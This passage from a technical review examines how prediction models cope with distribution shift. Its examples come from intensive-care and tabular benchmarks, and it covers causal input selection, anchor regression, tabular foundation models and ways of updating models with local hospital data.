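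Both sides, including Nastl and Hardt, blame the assumptions, but they disagree about what follows. If researchers who have read the literature cannot list stable inputs for ordinary survey and hospital data, a developer with less time probably can't either. Checking each input's stability first would help, but this requires outcomes from several sites, and an input that is stable at those sites may not be stable at the next one.

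Another objection is that stable models are meant to limit the error at the worst possible target, and the single test site in each task is unlikely to be the worst. In their simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal inputs gave the best accuracy at the new site only when the shift was strong. Still, causal inputs were not better in any of the 16 tasks. If they were better in 17% of all such tasks, the chance of seeing no such case among 16 would be about 5%. The result therefore makes it unlikely that causal inputs are often better, but it is compatible with an advantage in one task out of ten. The tasks also overlap (four use the same American census survey), so they provide less evidence than 16 independent tasks would.

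The benchmarks may penalise reliance on unstable inputs too little. In many of them, the models that are more accurate at the source are also more accurate at the target, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, an input that helps at the source usually helps at the target too, so leaving it out usually does harm. Such data cannot show how much a stable model helps when the relation between an input and the label reverses, as it did for colour in the coloured digits. However, a developer also needs to know how common such reversals are. If the benchmarks resemble the sites where people will use the models, the rarity of reversals in them is a good reason to prefer pooled training.

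### Letting an algorithm choose the causes

An algorithm might choose inputs better than people who label them by hand. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a network called cDEEP to predict six outcomes in intensive care, including death, sepsis and kidney injury, within the next 24 hours. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. The network learns a causal graph while it learns to predict, and uses only the inputs that the graph marks as direct causes. Depending on the outcome, it kept between 17 and 27 of the 39 inputs.

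The first test created a shift by training on patients aged 75 or under and testing on 71,012 admissions of older patients. cDEEP matched or beat invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and two other methods in most comparisons, although those methods used every input. A version of cDEEP trained further with all 39 inputs did even better than the causal version. A second test, which trained on patients admitted before 2014 and tested on later ones, led to similar conclusions.

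This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's result, but the causal labels are again open to question. cDEEP is trained with a penalty for every input it uses, so it keeps the inputs that improve its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This favours inputs that are useful at the source, whether or not they are stable. For example, the graph shows blood oxygen saturation as a cause of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, although Cheng and colleagues themselves say that it decreases in that syndrome.

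The test is also weak evidence about performance at new hospitals, because records from the same databases appear in both training and test data. Age is one of the inputs, so if risk depends on age and the readings in the same way on both sides of the cut-off, the shift is a covariate shift and the full set of inputs is stable. Leaving any of them out would then give a causal model no advantage.

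### When more source data makes things worse

Accuracy at the source and accuracy at the target do not always rise together. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied how their relation changes with the amount of training data. They assembled eight prediction tasks, including weather, flight delays, bank fraud and cooking times for food orders, and varied the training set from 10,000 to around ten million examples. In seven tasks the test data came from a later period than the training data, and in the eighth they came from different search queries. They also tested every model on held-out examples from the training period.

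For gradient boosting and neural networks, more training data usually reduced the error on the shifted test sets, sometimes up to the largest size. This supports pooled training, but the result depends on how one chooses among models. The researchers tuned their models and decided when to stop training using validation data from either the training period or a later one. This choice hardly mattered for small training sets. From around a million training examples, neural networks tuned on validation data from the training period kept improving on data from that period while getting worse on later data. The effect was strongest for weather, flight delays and cooking times, and it was smaller for gradient boosting.

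Model size explains part of this. The researchers trained 95,700 neural networks of different widths and settings. On data from the training period, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters usually did as well as networks many times larger. Selecting models on validation data from the training period therefore favours large networks whose extra capacity does not help later.

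A developer without target data has to validate on source data. Holding out a whole site or the most recent period is a better guide than holding out a random sample of records, as long as the held-out data differ from the rest in roughly the way the target will. Nastl and Hardt chose their models by accuracy at the training sites, so in their largest tasks both kinds of model might have done better at the new sites if they had been chosen differently.

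### Foundation models for tables

A tabular foundation model first learns from a huge number of tables. For a particular task, the user gives it training examples as context, and it predicts new cases without updating its parameters. Rubachev and colleagues tested several of these models, including TabPFN (versions 3 and 3.5), TabICLv2 and Kumo Tabular, with up to about a million examples as context. Additional examples reduced the error under natural shift on many tasks, more consistently for TabPFN 3.5 and Kumo than for TabPFN 3 and TabICLv2. On flight delays, cooking times and a financial forecasting task, the improvement stopped or reversed for some models as the context grew.

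The researchers then made three of the shifts more severe. In one, they trained on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and tested on flights from 2024. They also had between 5,000 and 40,000 validation examples from 2023, which a neural network used for tuning and early stopping and TabPFN 3.5 received as extra context. The extra context helped TabPFN a lot when the training set had few pandemic flights. But as the number of pandemic flights grew, TabPFN's predictions for 2024 became worse, while the neural network's stayed stable or improved. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

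One possible reason is dilution, since only about 1% of the context resembles the target when 5,000 recent flights are combined with 500,000 older ones. Importance weights would be a natural way to make the recent flights count more, but the experiment did not include them. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that foundation models need an explicit way to treat target examples differently from the rest.

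These results measure prediction error and do not explain why one model copes with a shift better than another. A good score on shifted data does not show that a model has identified any mechanisms, since ordinary gradient boosting can score well too. A causal explanation may still seem plausible because the first TabPFN models were trained on tables simulated from random causal graphs, and LimiX-2, which Rubachev and colleagues did not test, is described as a "contextual mechanism network" in the title of its September 2026 report. Testing that explanation would require changing one mechanism at a time in data with a known graph and checking whether the model's predictions change as the graph implies. The existing comparison does not clearly suggest an explanation, because even among the three sizes of Kumo, the larger versions did not consistently benefit more from additional examples.

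### How much accuracy a new hospital costs

Intensive care has some of the best evidence on how well models transfer between hospitals, because several large databases are open to researchers. Singh and colleagues used 70,126 stays at 179 American hospitals to predict death in hospital. They trained a logistic regression at each of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the other nine. Its 14 inputs included age and the worst vital signs of the first day. They used a sample of 1,631 stays for each model and held back a tenth of it for validation.

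The median AUROC at a new hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.778 and 0.832. AUROC fell by a median of 0.018 from the training hospital, but the changes varied widely. Models trained at the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087, while some other models scored higher at a new hospital than at the one where they were trained.

Such gains show why a drop in AUROC is an imperfect measure of failure to transfer. Some hospitals have patients who are easier to rank, perhaps because they include both very ill people and people recovering from routine surgery. A model trained at such a hospital will score lower elsewhere even if nobody could have built a better model for the new patients.

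The predicted probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. The calibration slope (b in the section on recalibration) had a median of 0.853 at the new hospital. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. The median slope fell by 0.074 between the training hospital and the new one, which suggests that about half of the shortfall from 1 was already present at the training hospital. Overfitting is a likely cause, because at a hospital with a death rate between 4% and 9%, a model with 14 inputs would have had only about 60 to 130 deaths to learn from.

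Pooling hospitals helped. When the researchers combined the hospitals within each of four regions and trained on 5,000 stays per region, the median AUROC in a new region was 0.804, with almost no loss, and the median calibration slope was 0.968. Each model also had three times as many patients, which must explain part of this improvement, so the experiment does not show how much was due to the variety of hospitals.

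Pooling did not remove differences between groups of patients. Singh and colleagues compared how often the models missed deaths in two groups: African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, and all other patients. The rates differed by a median of 9 percentage points when models moved between hospitals, and by 4 points when they moved between regions. Which group was worse off varied. Few patients in the smaller group died at any one hospital, so chance probably accounts for some of the difference. The overall AUROC would not have revealed the difference.

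### Anchor regression in nine databases

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a causal method in medicine so far, in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients in total. The models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future blood levels of lactate and creatinine, which are related to these conditions.

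The six source databases cover fairly ordinary intensive care. For each of the six, the researchers trained on the other five. They reserved the remaining three databases as especially different targets: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. At the children's hospital, creatinine levels are typically 40 to 50% lower than in the six source databases. The two Chinese databases contain few blood pressure readings, so the researchers had to change the rule for deciding that a patient did not have circulatory failure, and the outcome therefore means something slightly different there.

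They used the identity of the database as the anchor, so anchor regression penalised models whose predictions were too high on average in some databases and too low in others. They also developed anchor boosting, a version based on gradient boosting in which each new tree is fitted to reduce the same penalised error. The guarantee for linear models does not extend to anchor boosting, but decision trees have a practical advantage under large shifts because they predict a constant value outside the range of the training data, whereas a linear model keeps extrapolating.

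For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by about 1% at four of the nine targets and by about 3% at the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression reduced it by 1 to 3% at the two Chinese targets and at a hospital in Salzburg. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve by about 4% at the children's hospital and by about 1% at some other targets. The penalty helped little or not at all at the remaining targets.

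Because a gain of 1% sounds trivial, Londschien and colleagues expressed it as a number of patients. They trained ordinary models on 25, 35, 50 or more patients from the target, repeated this 20 times for each number, and found how many patients a local model needed to match the model trained elsewhere. This also avoids the difficulty with AUROC described above, because both models are tested on the same patients. At several targets, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the best anchor model as to match the model without the penalty. The gain at the children's hospital was modest by this measure, since fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match any of the models trained elsewhere, with or without anchors.

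The main practical difficulty is choosing γ, the strength of the penalty. The gains above require a well-chosen γ, which one can identify only with outcomes from the target. Londschien and colleagues also chose γ by leaving out one source database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider such values reasonable for targets similar to the sources but too low for the three especially different ones. Basing γ on the expected size of the shift, as the theory suggests, did not work well either. When they made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger, the best γ for linear models became about ten times smaller, which the theory does not explain.

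The choice of anchor mattered less than one might expect. The penalty still improved predictions at some targets when the anchors were diagnosis codes, which cannot be an outside influence on a stay because staff assign them at its end. Patient identity also worked as an anchor, even though a penalty with one category per patient applies to errors that persist throughout a patient's stay and has no obvious connection with differences between hospitals. Londschien and colleagues take these results as a sign that the method is robust to violations of its assumptions. The results also make it harder to attribute the improvement to causal stability, because a penalty on persistent errors might help for ordinary statistical reasons.

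Even with these reservations, this is the strongest positive result for a causal method on hospital data. Londschien and colleagues note that many other domain generalisation methods had provided little benefit over simple baselines in this setting. The result fits the theory in one respect, since the gains tended to be largest at the targets that differed most from the sources.

### What outside data are worth

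The same experiment shows when a hospital should stop relying on data from elsewhere. Londschien and colleagues compared three options for a hospital with a growing number of labelled patients: using the outside model unchanged, refitting it to local patients, and training a new model on local patients alone. For linear models, refitting chooses the coefficients that minimise

local squared error + α × (squared distance from the outside model's coefficients)

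A large α keeps the model close to the outside model, and α = 0 gives ordinary local training. For boosted trees, refitting keeps each tree's splits and changes only the predictions in its leaves. Each new prediction is a weighted average of the old value and a value estimated from local patients. Cross-validation on the local patients sets both α and the averaging weights.

With very few local patients, the unchanged model was best, because refitting added more noise than information. With more patients, refitting was best. For five of the six source databases, a local model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients to do as well as the outside model, and the outside data stopped helping once the hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For lactate and creatinine at the children's hospital, a local model needed only about 100 patients to match the outside model.

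A group that included several of the same researchers had earlier studied using more outside data and a larger model instead. They found that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. For a hospital with 2,000 patients, going from 100,000 outside patients to 400,000 would help about as much as adding 2,000 local patients. At a new hospital, their large model was worth several thousand local patients, similar to the values for anchor boosting.

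### Which update to choose

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared more ways of using local data. They predicted sepsis with three types of neural network, using 216,536 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, a database from a Swiss hospital. Depending on the pair of databases, 18 to 29 of the 48 repeatedly measured variables differed significantly by every summary statistic tested. Samples of this size make even small differences significant, but 16 to 18 variables also differed by a medium or large amount between the Swiss database and the American ones, compared with seven between the two American databases.

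The table shows the AUROC of the convolutional network, which tended to transfer best. It compares a model trained elsewhere with models trained on part or all of the local training data.

| Source and target | Source model, unchanged | 5% of local data | 10% | 50% | All local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Switzerland | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| Many US hospitals to Switzerland | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
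| Switzerland to Boston | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Switzerland to many US hospitals | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

A model trained on data from elsewhere scored 0.06 to 0.09 below a model trained on all the local data. At the Swiss hospital, it did about as well as a model trained on a tenth of the local data. That tenth is at most about 3,400 stays, since the whole Swiss database has 33,586. This number is within the range that Londschien and colleagues found for boosted trees and other outcomes.

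The researchers then compared ways of combining source and local data. They distinguish fine-tuning from fully retraining the source model on local patients. The other options were training on source and local data together, and doing the same while also aligning the features of the two hospitals, either by maximum mean discrepancy or by CORAL. Averaged over the networks and pairs of databases, the ranking depended on the number of local stays:

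- Up to 8,000 stays, full retraining was best, followed by training on the combined data.
- Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, alignment was best and varied least from case to case. It improved the AUROC by 3 to 8% over retraining and fine-tuning.
- Above 32,000 stays, training on the combined data had the highest AUROC, while local data alone gave the highest area under the precision-recall curve.

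Fine-tuning, which earlier studies of sepsis prediction usually relied on, did consistently worse than the best alternatives. This may not apply to every version of fine-tuning, because the experiments did not include methods that add a few new parameters to a fixed network or use different learning rates for different layers.

Alignment had an advantage here over the usual setting, where target data are unlabelled, because the network also learned from the outcomes of local patients. Features that matched ill patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other would have increased its training error. The good results therefore do not refute the objections to aligning features without target outcomes.

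The two intensive care studies disagree somewhat about the value of outside data at intermediate local sample sizes. Londschien and colleagues found that outside data stopped helping at 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, whereas Tranchellini and colleagues found alignment with outside data most useful at 8,000 to 32,000 local stays. The studies predicted different outcomes, and neural networks may need more local data than boosted trees before outside data stops helping. Neither group tested the other's methods, so it is unclear whether alignment would also beat refitting an anchor model.

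Some differences between these databases may not require a learning method to correct. In one database, the share of immature neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) ranged from 0 to 100%, compared with 0 to 10% in the others. Tranchellini and colleagues suspect that the laboratories reported the test differently. If so, converting the values to a common scale would remove the shift, as calibrating the monitors did in the fictional sepsis case. The researchers assumed that the definition of sepsis worked the same way in all three databases and did not test for differences in the outcome.

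### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies compares importance weighting, domain adaptation and causal selection on the same data. Nastl and Hardt come closest, because they also ran adversarial alignment, CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy on the tasks with several training sites. They included methods that give more weight to the groups with the highest loss, but none that weights source examples by how closely they resemble the target.

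| Study | Importance weighting | Feature alignment | Updating with local outcomes | Causal or stability-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Londschien and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tranchellini and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In smaller comparisons, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf tested kernel mean matching alongside their own causal approach on photographs and product reviews (see the section on domain adaptation). For clinical prediction models, Ploddi and colleagues searched four databases for methods that aim to improve transfer from the start of development. Of the 1,761 articles they found, up to September 2023, only 13 qualified. Citation searches and a list of papers they already knew added five more, and fewer than half of the 18 used causal knowledge. They report that developers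 rarely use such causal methods in practice, and recommend comparing the approaches on simulated and real datasets.

The choice of measure also prevents a fair test of some remedies. Correcting a model's probabilities for a new prevalence, or recalibrating them with a positive slope, does not change how it ranks patients, so neither can improve the AUROC even when it makes every predicted risk more accurate. For example, one paper that Ploddi and colleagues reviewed combined models from several healthcare databases and tested the combination on a database left out of training. The combination ranked new patients better, but its predicted risks were still poorly calibrated, and recalibrating them with local outcomes might have easily corrected this.
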